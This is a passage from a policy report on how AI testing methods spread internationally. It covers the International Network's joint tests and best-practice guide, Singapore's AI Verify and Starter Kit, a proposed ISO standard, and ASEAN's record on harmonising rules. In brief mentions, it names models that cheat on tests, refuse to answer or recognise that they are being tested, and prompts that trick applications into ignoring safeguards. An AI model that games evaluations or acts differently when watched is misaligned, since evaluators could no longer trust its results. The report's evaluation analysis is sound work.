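Developers can hire translators but are less likely to know which frauds are common in Nairobi or what a Canadian court would treat as a violation. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. When Singapore's staff translated Kenya's tasks into Hindi, they replaced M-Pesa, a mobile payment service, with Airtel Money.

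### How small choices change a hacking score

Britain led the other part of the July 2025 exercise, which tested two open-weight models on hacking. Australia and the EU's AI Office also ran tests, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. The models had ten attempts at each of 119 tasks, 40 from a hard benchmark called Cybench and 79 from an easier one called InterCode.

The number of attempts greatly affects the results. On InterCode, one model solved 39 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 45. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, an institute that allows one attempt will usually conclude that the model can't do it. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%.

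Another setting, called temperature, controls how random a model's output is. Raising it made one model worse at hacking and hardly affected the other. Seah and colleagues' detailed results and their list of key findings contradict each other about which model got worse, so an evaluator should check the underlying data before using that result.

Models solved almost no additional tasks when they could produce 5 million tokens of text instead of 2.5 million. In AISI's later work, larger computing budgets did change agents' measured ability, which suggests that this finding does not hold for newer models and that advice on testing methods can go out of date as quickly as test scores.

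Some of the failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually named "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search of the records found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The models could still have solved these tasks another way, but their scores may understate what they could do.

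### Who controls the joint tests

Adan and colleagues went through the reports on the three exercises and recorded who designed the tests and who ran the models. Singapore and Britain did both in all three. Australia ran models in the two later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran them in the last one. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs.

Kenya's role grew from grading Kiswahili answers to writing new tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the grading guide. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya is allowed to rerun or continue the test. They argue that taking part in an evaluation does not give an institute authority over it. The reports may leave out some of the work, and they don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

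Singapore led part of every exercise despite its small size. It brought its own software, grading guides and staff to run the tests. Kenya would need computing power and engineers to do the same, even with open-weight models. National wealth does not explain which countries led, however, because Canada is rich. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

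### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- set clear objectives before they start
- explain their methods so that others can repeat the work
- decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary use, and adjust the test to fit
- check the quality of both the design and the results, for example by reading transcripts
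- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- report uncertainty and make tests realistic
- consider different languages and cultures

Few evaluators would object to any of these, but the members disagreed on five open questions. Besides the use of risk models, they had not settled what to prioritise when money and time are short, how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, how flexible a report template should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. The template matters because results are hard to compare if every institute reports different details.

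Three members have since proposed answers. Canada addressed disclosure, and Singapore recommended testing whole systems in realistic conditions and grading them with rules, models and people. France's institute, INESIA, addressed priorities. It advises evaluators to ask what decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then to start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. This approach would suit an institute with a small budget.

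### The July 2026 guide

The Network's first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. It takes them through six main steps:

1. Decide why the test is needed and define exactly what it should measure.
2. Choose benchmarks that measure it, and check their quality, their difficulty and the risk that the model saw the answers in training.
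3. Plan the procedure. Scoring should be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance.
4. Try out prompts and settings to draw out the model's ability, using different questions from those that will produce the final score.
5. Write the code, try it on a few questions, then run the full test and keep complete records.
6. Look for faults, including models that cheat, refuse to answer or recognise that they are being tested.

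The fourth step guards against the common mistake of adjusting prompts until a model does well on certain questions, then using those same questions as a fair test. The guide suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, 70–80% for adjustment and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 questions, that could mean 5, 150 and 45. If the model gets half of the last 45 right, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the method is hard to use with a small benchmark. The guide presents the percentages as a starting point and notes that the number of questions matters more.

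The guide does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. It also excludes agents, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safeguards), assessments by subject experts, human uplift studies, and tests of propensity (how a model tends to behave). It would therefore not cover SecureBio's refusal tests, AISI's simulated networks or the laboratory trial with novices. The guide helps with two of the six decisions in an evaluation norm, namely which test to use and how to run it. It doesn't set a pass mark or address who should test, when, or what should happen afterwards. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

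The guide also has no advice on translation or on testing in several languages, although the members had agreed in February that evaluators should consider language and culture. None of the 27 works in its bibliography is a report on the joint tests. The guide does tell evaluators to check automatic graders against human judgement on a sample, as the joint tests would suggest, but it includes little of what Kenya, Canada and the other members learned about testing outside English.

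### Whose norms the guide carries

The guide builds mainly on the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, an American document on automated benchmark tests of language models. It refers to the draft ten times and takes three design principles from it: results should be comparable, tests should reflect real use, and costs should stay under control.

Other members' work appears less often. The guide cites Singapore's Starter Kit for testing AI applications three times and recommends Moonshot alongside Britain's Inspect. It mentions the EU's Code of Practice once in the text, in a footnote on the scientific standards in Appendix 3. Citations are a crude measure of influence, but by that measure the EU, the only member with a binding testing duty, had less influence than Singapore. The members seem to have drawn on whatever work evaluators could use directly.

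The United States has been open about its aims in the Network. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. The agency wants the group's technical work to reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. It also noted that the February consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft on benchmark tests.

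The Network's first guide covers the same kind of test as the American draft. This choice of subject shows American influence more clearly than the separation of adjustment questions from final ones, which is not a particularly American practice. A small state that wants guidance on multilingual tests could likewise bring a finished draft to the other members.

### Has any developer adopted a Network method?

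None of the Network's publications names a developer that has adopted one of its methods. Developers attended the meetings in San Diego and Seoul, but attending did not commit them to anything. Scale AI, a company that tests models, offered developers a way to test a model once and share the results with the Network's institutes. Participation was voluntary, and there is no public sign that any developer took part.

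The joint tests also put little pressure on companies. Keeping the models' scores anonymous probably made cooperation easier, but it means neither Mistral nor Google has to explain a poor result in Kiswahili.

The guide could still reach developers through the outside evaluators they use. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomes calls by frontier companies to embed evaluators. It asks that evaluators have editorial control, no significant commercial ties to the companies, and the freedom to publish their methods and findings. The Network's guide covers the technical side of evaluation but none of these conditions, so an evaluator could follow it fully while the developer decided what became public.

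### Methods before rules

The pilot's reading scores are the strongest argument for the Network's approach. Suppose the Network's members had agreed to require extra safeguards for every model that scored above 80. The rule would have applied to Llama in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore, even though all three had tested the same model on the same benchmark. Such differences would make mutual recognition difficult, because a developer could look for the institute whose method gave the most convenient score. Small states gain most from accepting each other's tests, so in practice they need shared methods.

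But governments can require testing before shared methods exist. The EU made testing a legal duty first and is still working out the details. That duty gives companies a reason to care about the results. Its Code already requires valid and reproducible tests, so the AI Office, as a member of the Network, could use the guide to help judge whether a developer's benchmark tests meet that standard. Even if institutes measured a risk in the same way, their governments could still disagree about how much of it to accept.

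## Singapore: published test methods and formal standards

Singapore publishes voluntary methods for testing AI. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital economy, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, do most of this work. A free method that saves companies work can spread even if it comes from a country with a small market.

### What each tool does

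AI Verify, which dates from 2022, is a testing framework for organisations that build or use AI. Its core is a checklist of processes under 11 governance principles, such as safety and fairness. One item recommends regular tests for possible harms. A company collects evidence for each item and can show the finished report to its customers.

Project Moonshot is free software that combines benchmarks with red-teaming to test language models and the applications built on them. The Network used it to run its multilingual tests. IMDA is also writing Moonshot benchmarks on Singapore's law and on facts about South-East Asia, subjects that American developers have little reason to cover.

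IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) explains how to test a finished application, such as a bank's chatbot, before launch. It covers five risks: false answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts that trick the application into ignoring its safeguards.

Singapore has a separate governance framework for organisations that deploy AI agents. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*, it covers the risks of agents and ways to manage them, and keeps humans ultimately accountable. An update in May 2026 added case studies from companies. The framework is more a guide to managing agents than a set of tests.

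### Testing for false answers

For example, a tester might use the Starter Kit's method on a shop's chatbot that answers questions about refunds. The tester first writes questions that customers are likely to ask, along with the correct answers, then puts the questions to the chatbot and compares its replies with those answers.

Long replies are hard to mark as simply right or wrong, so the tester splits them into separate claims. Suppose the chatbot's reply about headphones contains five claims, one of which is that the customer has 14 days to return them. The shop actually allows 21 days, and the other four claims are correct. The model answer contains six claims. The tester calculates two scores:

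- Precision is the share of the chatbot's claims that are correct: 4 / 5 = 80%.
- Completeness is the share of the model answer that the chatbot gave: 4 / 6 ≈ 67%.

The next step is to find the cause. Many such chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the company's documents and passes the text it finds to a language model. If the search found last year's policy, which allowed 14 days, the search caused the error. If it found the right page and the model still wrote "14 days", the model did not follow its source. The shop would fix the first fault by improving the search, and might fix the second by changing the model's instructions.

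The tester also asks questions outside the chatbot's subject, such as whether parents should be held responsible for their children's crimes. The chatbot passes if it declines to answer.

IMDA lets each organisation set its own pass mark, because a medical chatbot needs to be more accurate than one that writes poems. It recommends setting the mark before the test, so that nobody changes it after seeing the score. For some failures, such as illegal content, the threshold should be zero. For others, a company can compare the application with human staff, an earlier version or the underlying model.

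Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass threshold of 95% safe responses. An application could therefore give 80 unsafe responses and still pass, although even one serious failure, such as harmful specialist advice, would require investigation.

### The Assurance Pilot

Much of the Starter Kit came from experience testing real applications. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore. The applications included Changi Airport's visitor chatbot, a hospital's system for summarising medical reports, and an assistant for investigating money laundering.

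The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how testers evaluated 17 applications. Standard benchmarks were of limited use, and testers used them for only five applications. Finding or creating realistic test data was a problem in 13 cases. Most testers used a language model to grade answers, but they also needed human experts to check its grades.

The hospital's case shows why. A general measure of summary quality might give every fact equal weight. A colonoscopy summary with 19 of 20 facts right would then score 95%, even if the missing fact was the number of polyps. The tester, SoftServe, therefore added two checks. It compared the extracted facts with an expert's version, then ran them through the medical guidelines' decision tree to see which follow-up they implied. Ordinary code could do both, so the hospital depended less on a model's judgement.

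Many of the tests took 50–100 hours over two to four weeks, far less work than building a cyber range like AISI's. But most testers used only a few hundred test cases. With 300 independent prompts, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100 attempts, but only a 26% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 1,000.

Testers need about 92,000 independent prompts to have a 99.99% chance of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. In a guest article in the report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 are enough. That many would give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure even once, so testers who followed this advice would be overconfident.

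The organisers did not ask to see the test results, which may have made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals. As a result, the pilot provides evidence about testing methods but not about how safe the applications were.

IMDA and the Foundation have continued the work through the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), which opened in July 2025 and also matches companies with testers. In May 2026 Singapore announced a scheme to accredit testing firms. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the scheme will check firms' skills against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. If foreign customers come to trust it, firms elsewhere will have a commercial reason to learn Singapore's methods.

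### Crosswalks to larger frameworks

Singapore has used crosswalks, documents that map one framework's requirements onto another's, to connect AI Verify to frameworks that more companies already follow. NIST (2023) published the first crosswalk with IMDA, linking AI Verify to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American guide.

The first requirement in the American framework, GOVERN 1, is that an organisation have clear and effective policies for managing AI risks. The crosswalk links it to 17 items in AI Verify, including two on safety and three on fairness. A company that has collected evidence for those items can reuse it when an American customer asks about GOVERN 1. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, adopting one framework can help a company meet the criteria of the other.

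AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) maps AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The standard's section on internal organisation, which covers staff roles and the reporting of concerns, corresponds to three AI Verify items on accountability and one on organisation. Another crosswalk, from NIST (2025), covers the American guidance on generative AI.

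Singapore did not have to persuade anyone to give up the American framework or the ISO standard. In the earlier worked example, a crosswalk would reduce d, the documentation cost for each extra market. It would do little to reduce F, the evaluation cost, because it mostly matches policies and processes.

The mapping also works in reverse, so an American company can use its NIST paperwork to answer questions based on AI Verify without running a Singaporean test. A crosswalk is weaker than mutual recognition because neither government promises to accept the other's results. It shows which requirements overlap but doesn't prove that meeting one set fully satisfies the other.

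### How a national method becomes an international standard

In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind. The proposed standard covers benchmarking and red-teaming and builds on AI Verify and the Starter Kit.

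The proposal went to SC 42, the AI subcommittee of a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Under the two organisations' rules, a standard usually goes through five stages:

1. A national standards body proposes a project. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve it, and in a committee the size of SC 42 at least five must commit experts to the work.
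2. The experts write a working draft.
3. The participating countries comment on a committee draft, and the experts revise it.
4. Countries vote on a Draft International Standard. It needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it.
5. ISO and IEC publish the standard, sometimes after a final vote.

ISO admits one national standards body per country and gives each one vote, so Singapore's vote counts as much as China's or America's. If 36 participating countries all vote yes or no on a draft, ten votes against will block it. A group of small states can therefore block a draft that suits only the largest countries, but it needs the support of many other countries to pass its own. The EU has no vote, but its member states have one each, so they can easily outvote the United States when they agree.

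Singapore gains more from drafting standards than from its single vote on them. The country that proposes a project normally nominates the project leader, and other countries then have to argue for changes to an existing text. Büthe and Mattli's work on private standard-setting suggests that this early preparation matters a good deal.

Hosting meetings also helps Singapore influence standards. The subcommittee held its April 2026 meeting there, with more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts expected. Alongside it, IMDA and EnterpriseSG, a government agency that promotes business, arranged training with the American National Standards Institute for ASEAN members. Neighbours that learn how the committee works can supply experts and votes for later projects.

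Ireland, another small state, has also taken a leading role. David Filip, then at a research centre in Dublin, convened SC 42's working group on trustworthy AI in its early years. The group's subjects included the robustness of AI systems, which is relevant to testing, but leading a group is different from having a national test method adopted.

Like the Network's guide, the proposed standard would mainly help people choose and run a test. Speed is a problem, because an ISO standard often takes about three years and frontier developers release several models a year. Galvez (2026), in *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework*, reports that officials at the April meeting called for earlier standard-setting for this reason. Officials could standardise how to document and repeat a test, which changes slowly, and leave the test questions to benchmarks that are easier to update.

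### Why trade rules favour international standards

ISO standards are voluntary, but trade law gives governments a reason to use them. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. A safety regulation that follows an international standard is also presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another government can try to rebut this. Similar rules apply to the tests and certificates that show whether a product complies.

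Peru used these rules against the EU, which let sellers use the name "sardines" only for a species found mainly in European waters. An international food standard allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifier, such as their country of origin. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have based its regulation on the standard. A small state that gets its test into an ISO standard could, in principle, gain similar protection when it requires that test.

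The protection is weaker for frontier AI because the agreement covers goods, such as a car or medical device with AI inside. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet is probably supplying a service, and the WTO's agreement on services gives international standards a smaller role. Enforcement has also become harder, because the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments.

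A method from Singapore could also reach frontier developers through the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow formal European standards are presumed to comply with the Act, and European standards bodies can adopt ISO texts, including one that contained Singapore's method. This would work only if the Europeans judged the method good enough for the Act's testing duties.

### Which frontier developers have joined

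Several frontier developers belong to the AI Verify Foundation. Google and Microsoft appear in IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, alongside IBM. AI Verify Foundation's *What Our General Members Say* includes statements from OpenAI, Meta and Kimi, the brand of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot AI has no connection with Project Moonshot. Alibaba Cloud is also a member. In July 2026, the general members' statements did not include one from Anthropic.

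Membership is weak evidence that a company has adopted Singapore's tests. In their statements, OpenAI says it supports Singapore's efforts to promote best practices, Meta says it wants to contribute to the dialogue, and Kimi says it hopes to exchange experiences, but none of them mentions running Singapore's tests on its own models before release.

The Starter Kit's acknowledgements list organisations that gave feedback, joined IMDA's programmes or shared case studies. Meta and Mistral AI are also among them, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not. None of the named deployers in the Assurance Pilot trains frontier models.

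### Do the tools reach the companies that build models?

Critics can fairly object that voluntary tools like these reach the companies that deploy models but miss those that build them. The pilot required testers to examine the whole application, and the accreditation scheme covers firms that test applications. IMDA chose this focus because applications affect the public most directly. But a bank has no reason to test whether the model behind its chatbot could help someone make a virus, and the Starter Kit's five risks do not include biological weapons or loss of control over a model, both central to the EU's Code.

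An earlier draft catalogue of evaluations from Singapore did address developers. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, it recommended a minimum set of safety tests for them to run before releasing a language model. That recommendation was also voluntary.

Deployers can put some pressure on developers because they are customers. The Starter Kit recommends that an application be at least as safe as the model underneath it, so a deployer may have to test that model as well. If a bank finds that one model leaks customer data more often than another, the bank can switch. The first developer then has a commercial reason to fix the problem, and the fix may reach every country where the model is sold. This works best for faults that customers can see. It doesn't help when every model has the same weakness, or when the danger falls on people other than the customer.

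Voluntary tools may therefore plausibly improve accuracy, privacy and performance in local languages, but they are a poor substitute for pre-release tests of dangerous capabilities, which require access that only the developer can give.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has reached AI developers more directly by bringing their researchers together. In April 2025 it hosted a conference that produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI attended, as did academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Few governments could have assembled that group, and Singapore's good relations with both the United States and China probably helped.

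The participants agreed on research priorities in three areas, which Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Continues Efforts to Align International AI Governance Frameworks* summarises:

- Risk assessment: measuring the effects of AI precisely and repeatably, and making outside audits possible.
- Development: specifying how a system should behave, building it to that specification and verifying the result.
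- Control: monitoring AI systems after release and intervening when something goes wrong.

The first area is closest to evaluation norms. Singapore's proposed ISO standard is also meant to make measurement precise and repeatable, so the conference gave American and Chinese researchers a shared reason to work on a problem that Singapore was already trying to standardise. But the Consensus is a research agenda that doesn't commit developers to a test or a threshold, and the researchers who attended could not bind their employers or governments.

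## ASEAN: earlier harmonisation and the plans for AI testing

Singapore's test methods would matter far more to a foreign developer if its neighbours adopted them together. ASEAN, their regional bloc, has had eleven members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025 (Xinhua, *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines*, 2026). Their combined population is almost 700 million, well above the EU's. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) cites a forecast that the region's digital economy will reach $368 billion in 2026.

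A foreign company in ASEAN still faces eleven sets of national laws. ASEAN has been trying since the 1990s to harmonise its members' rules for goods, and the results give some idea of what it could do for AI.

### How ASEAN makes a common rule

ASEAN decides by consensus, so any member can hold up a proposal. A technical rule usually goes through four stages:

1. Officials from the national regulators draft it in a working group.
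2. Ministers from all the members agree to it.
3. Each government writes it into national law, at its own speed.
4. National regulators apply it, and a committee of officials keeps it up to date.

Most of the delay happens in the third stage. In the EU, governments must turn a directive into national law, and the Court of Justice can fine those that don't. ASEAN also calls some of its agreements "directives", but it has no such court and no regulator like the European Commission. It has a procedure for settling trade disputes, though governments have preferred to negotiate. The ASEAN Secretariat coordinates the work but cannot compel governments to comply.

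The members can also agree to let some of them go ahead first, an arrangement the ASEAN Charter calls "ASEAN Minus X". This prevents the slowest country from blocking everyone, but companies may then face a "regional" rule that applies in only half of the region.

### Cosmetics and medical devices

The ASEAN Cosmetic Directive is probably the bloc's most successful common rule. Members signed the agreement in 2003 and set January 2008 as the start date. They took its structure and its lists of banned and restricted ingredients from the EU's Cosmetics Directive of 1976. To sell a new shampoo, a company now notifies the authority and keeps a file showing that the product is safe, rather than waiting for a regulator to register it. Inspectors check products already in the shops.

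Several of the larger members switched to notification around 2008, but Indonesia's system did not start until 2011. Foreign manufacturers gained a good deal, because a formula that met EU rules needed little or no change for South-East Asia. However, a local company still has to notify the authority in each country, and governments can add their own requirements. Indonesia, for example, set October 2026 as the deadline for cosmetics to carry either halal certification or a label stating that they are not halal.

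Harmonisation has been slower for medical devices. Members signed the ASEAN Medical Device Directive in 2014, which they based on guidance from the Global Harmonization Task Force, a group of regulators and manufacturers from the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. The directive sorts devices into four classes by risk and gives companies a common template for their applications.

Singapore already had a similar system when it signed, and Malaysia had passed its own law in 2012. Thailand did not move to risk-based classification until 2021, and Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar have been even slower. A foreign manufacturer can reuse much of its paperwork across the region, but it needs a registered local representative and a separate approval in each country.

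### Medicines, drug factories and electrical goods

To sell a new medicine, a company submits a file of evidence on the medicine's quality, safety and effectiveness. ASEAN's common technical dossier sets a single layout for this file across the region. Members adapted it from the format that American, European and Japanese regulators had agreed through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Members aimed to use the dossier by the end of 2008, but the poorer ones took longer.

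ASEAN's format for drug applications has four parts and the ICH format has five, so a company with an ICH file has to rearrange it for most of the region. Singapore accepts either format. Each country still assesses the evidence itself and may reach a different decision.

Two agreements go further by using mutual recognition. In 2002 members agreed to accept each other's test reports on electrical goods without repeating the tests. The reports must come from laboratories that a participating government has listed as competent. The tests follow IEC standards, which manufacturers around the world already use. A kettle maker may still need a national certificate, because countries such as Indonesia and Thailand have kept their own marks.

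The other agreement dates from 2009 and covers inspections of drug factories. If Malaysian inspectors have approved a factory in Malaysia, Indonesia can rely on their report instead of sending its own team. The inspectors must first show that they work to the standards of the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, an international body of inspectorates. Singapore joined that scheme in 2000, Malaysia in 2002, Indonesia in 2012 and Thailand in 2016. A foreign drug company with a factory in Singapore could therefore benefit long before one with a factory in a country whose inspectors hadn't yet qualified.

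### Contract clauses for data

ASEAN's main digital precedent is weaker than any of these. In January 2021 its digital ministers approved the Model Contractual Clauses, ready-made contract terms for companies that send personal data to each other across borders. Companies may use, adapt or ignore them, and national privacy law still applies.

The EU has its own standard clauses, and it has published a guide with ASEAN showing where the two sets overlap. ASEAN (2026) reported after the digital ministers' meeting in January 2026 that officials were preparing a similar guide with China. Officials were also still promoting the ASEAN clauses five years after approving them, which suggests that many companies do not yet use them. The guides help companies that work with several sets of clauses, much as Singapore's crosswalks help those that work with several AI frameworks, but they don't require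 anyone to accept the other side's terms.

### Did ASEAN import its standards?

For goods, it mostly did. In all five cases, members started from a text that richer countries or international bodies had already written.

| ASEAN instrument | Main model | What a company saves | What each country keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic Directive (2003) | EU directive of 1976 | Reformulating products and waiting for approval | Its own notification |
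| Medical Device Directive (2014) | Global Harmonization Task Force | Writing a new kind of application for each country | Its own approval |
| Common technical dossier (due by end of 2008) | ICH format | Rearranging the file for each country | Its own approval |
| Electrical test reports (2002) | IEC standards | Repeat laboratory tests | Its own certificate and mark |
| Drug-factory inspections (2009) | Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme | Repeat inspections | Its decision on the medicine |
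| Model Contractual Clauses (2021) | ASEAN's own privacy framework | Drafting a contract | Its own privacy law |

Importing an existing text has advantages for a bloc that works by consensus. Members only have to decide whether to adopt it, and exporters already comply with it. But members have little say over its content.

An important exception is the test of how long a medicine lasts, in which drug companies store samples for months or years at a fixed temperature and humidity. In 2003 the ICH recommended 30°C and 65% relative humidity for hot countries. ASEAN's regulators considered this too dry for much of South-East Asia and chose 75%. In 2005 a World Health Organization committee split its hot-climate category in two to accommodate ASEAN's condition, and in 2006 the ICH withdrew its own guideline. Companies that want to sell medicines in the region now have to supply data from tests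 at the higher humidity.

ASEAN changed how the world's largest drug companies test their products, although few of those companies come from the region. It helped that its members had good local evidence, since the climate is easy to measure, and that they asked for a different setting on a test companies already ran. They also acted together, and companies wanted to sell in their market.

In AI testing, the nearest equivalent to climate is probably language. In the International Network's tests, automatic graders often missed harmful answers in Telugu or Kiswahili. A developer that already tests its safeguards in English could run the same prompts in Thai or Vietnamese. ASEAN would have to show that the English results are misleading for its languages, as it showed that the drier test was misleading for its climate.

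### Why some rules took hold faster

Six cases are too few to separate the causes, but they suggest a pattern. The cosmetics rule began with a foreign text that had been in force for almost three decades. Cosmetics are fairly low-risk, so regulators gave up little when they stopped approving each product in advance. Large exporters also wanted the change.

Medical device harmonisation also had a foreign model and exporters who wanted it, but many members had no device law to amend and too few experts to assess a product such as a pacemaker. A common template does not help a government that cannot assess what a company enters in it. This suggests expertise matters at least as much as agreement on the text.

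The need for trust slowed down the factory inspections, because a country will not rely on its neighbour's inspectors unless it thinks they are competent. An outside scheme with its own entry requirements spared members from judging each other. AI testing has no equivalent scheme. Singapore's new accreditation of testing firms may become one, but its neighbours would have to accept Singapore's judgement of who is competent.

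### The guides of 2024 and 2025

ASEAN adopted its first common text on AI, the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, in February 2024. In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, described it as a baseline standard for the region (Kao, 2025). The Guide sets out seven principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, and advises organisations on matters such as how much human oversight a system needs.

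In January 2025, ASEAN's digital ministers approved an expansion of the bloc's AI governance guide to cover generative AI, and also approved a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025–2030. One of the expanded guide's nine themes is testing and assurance, which includes third-party testing.

ASEAN also borrowed these texts, but from one of its own members, Singapore. The 2024 Guide closely follows the structure of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, and the expansion's nine themes match those of Singapore's framework for generative AI. A small state wrote a usable text early and its neighbours adopted much of it, as theories of diffusion through learning and emulation describe. This makes Singapore the most likely source of any future ASEAN test.

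Neither guide is binding. *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (Modern Diplomacy, 2026) points out that the guides cannot override national law and that each member adopts them as its capacity allows. The article argues for a binding regional regulation, which would give members collective leverage against misuse. ASEAN's record makes such a regulation unlikely soon, and it would still depend on eleven governments for enforcement.

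### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

In January 2025 ASEAN's digital ministers backed a Malaysian project to create a regional body for AI safety. Malaysia then ran a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). ASEAN leaders adopted the declaration creating the body, ASEAN AI Safe, at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). The body is separate from the International Network of testing institutes, in which Singapore is the only ASEAN member.

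CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* reports that participation in the network is voluntary and creates no legal duties. The network will share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards, working under ASEAN's senior digital officials and their Working Group on AI Governance. The leaders left its operations and funding for ministers to settle, and asked Malaysia to bring them a proposal.

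The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) gave the expected timing. In January 2026 Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the network's secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). He described the network's work as capacity building, preparing regulators and safeguards. In their own statement, the ministers mentioned a commitment to "operationalise" the network, but no operating plan or budget.

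By early December 2026 there was little public sign that ASEAN AI Safe had started work, and none that it had tested a model. A year is not long by ASEAN's standards, since its cosmetics agreement took effect more than four years after it was signed, but AI developers released several generations of models in that year.

### The reported "safety seal"

*ASEAN's New AI and Data Frameworks Push Connectivity to Intelligence* (Tan, 2026), an account of the January 2026 meeting on a website for data-protection professionals, reports that the Working Group on AI Governance had developed a much more ambitious scheme, a Regional AI Testing and Benchmarking Framework, or "ASEAN Safety Test". Firms would be able to use a single safety seal across the bloc. If this were true, ASEAN would have gone further for AI than it ever did for cosmetics.

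The ministers' joint statement mentions no seal, no regional test and no duty to accept one. In it, the ministers noted the working group's progress on dialogue with industry and on capacity building, and praised a set of industry recommendations for being "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks". At the same meeting, they adopted ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026). *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026* (2026), a summary of the meeting and declaration by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists policy harmonisation and joint safety efforts among the AI commitments, but no test or seal. Digital Policy Alert's *Hanoi Digital Declaration* adds regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

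Tan's article also wrongly dates the official creation of ASEAN AI Safe to the Hanoi meeting, three months after the leaders had created it. It names the body's two partners as the British and American "AI Safety Institutes", although both had changed their names in 2025.

The report may still have some basis. The *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers’ Joint Statement* (2026), signed on 15 January, commits the ministers to deeper cooperation on AI testing, safety benchmarks and evaluation methods, partly through an "ASEAN Programme on AI Governance and Safety Testing". The ministers also endorsed 17 digital projects for 2026 without listing them in their main statement, and a testing project could be among them.

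The word "benchmarking" may have added to the confusion. The Responsible AI Roadmap (ASEAN, 2025) builds on a "Benchmarking Framework" from a 2023 research brief on responsible AI in South-East Asia. The brief's title refers to tracking, so the framework probably compares countries' policies rather than testing models. ASEAN appears to have a programme of work on testing but no agreed common test, let alone a seal.

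### The digital economy agreement

ASEAN now has a binding agreement that covers AI, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA). Talks began in September 2023, and ASEAN (2026) announced in May that officials had resolved the last issues. Members signed the agreement on 14 November 2026. Cepeda reports that DEFA sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. It takes effect 180 days after signing, which would be in mid-May 2027.

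Before the signing, observers disagreed about what the agreement would require for AI. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), predicted that it would be the first trade pact to require shared AI testbeds and common safeguards for "high-impact" models. Japan's trade promotion agency (JETRO, 2025) expected only cooperation and the sharing of good practice, with no binding obligations on AI.

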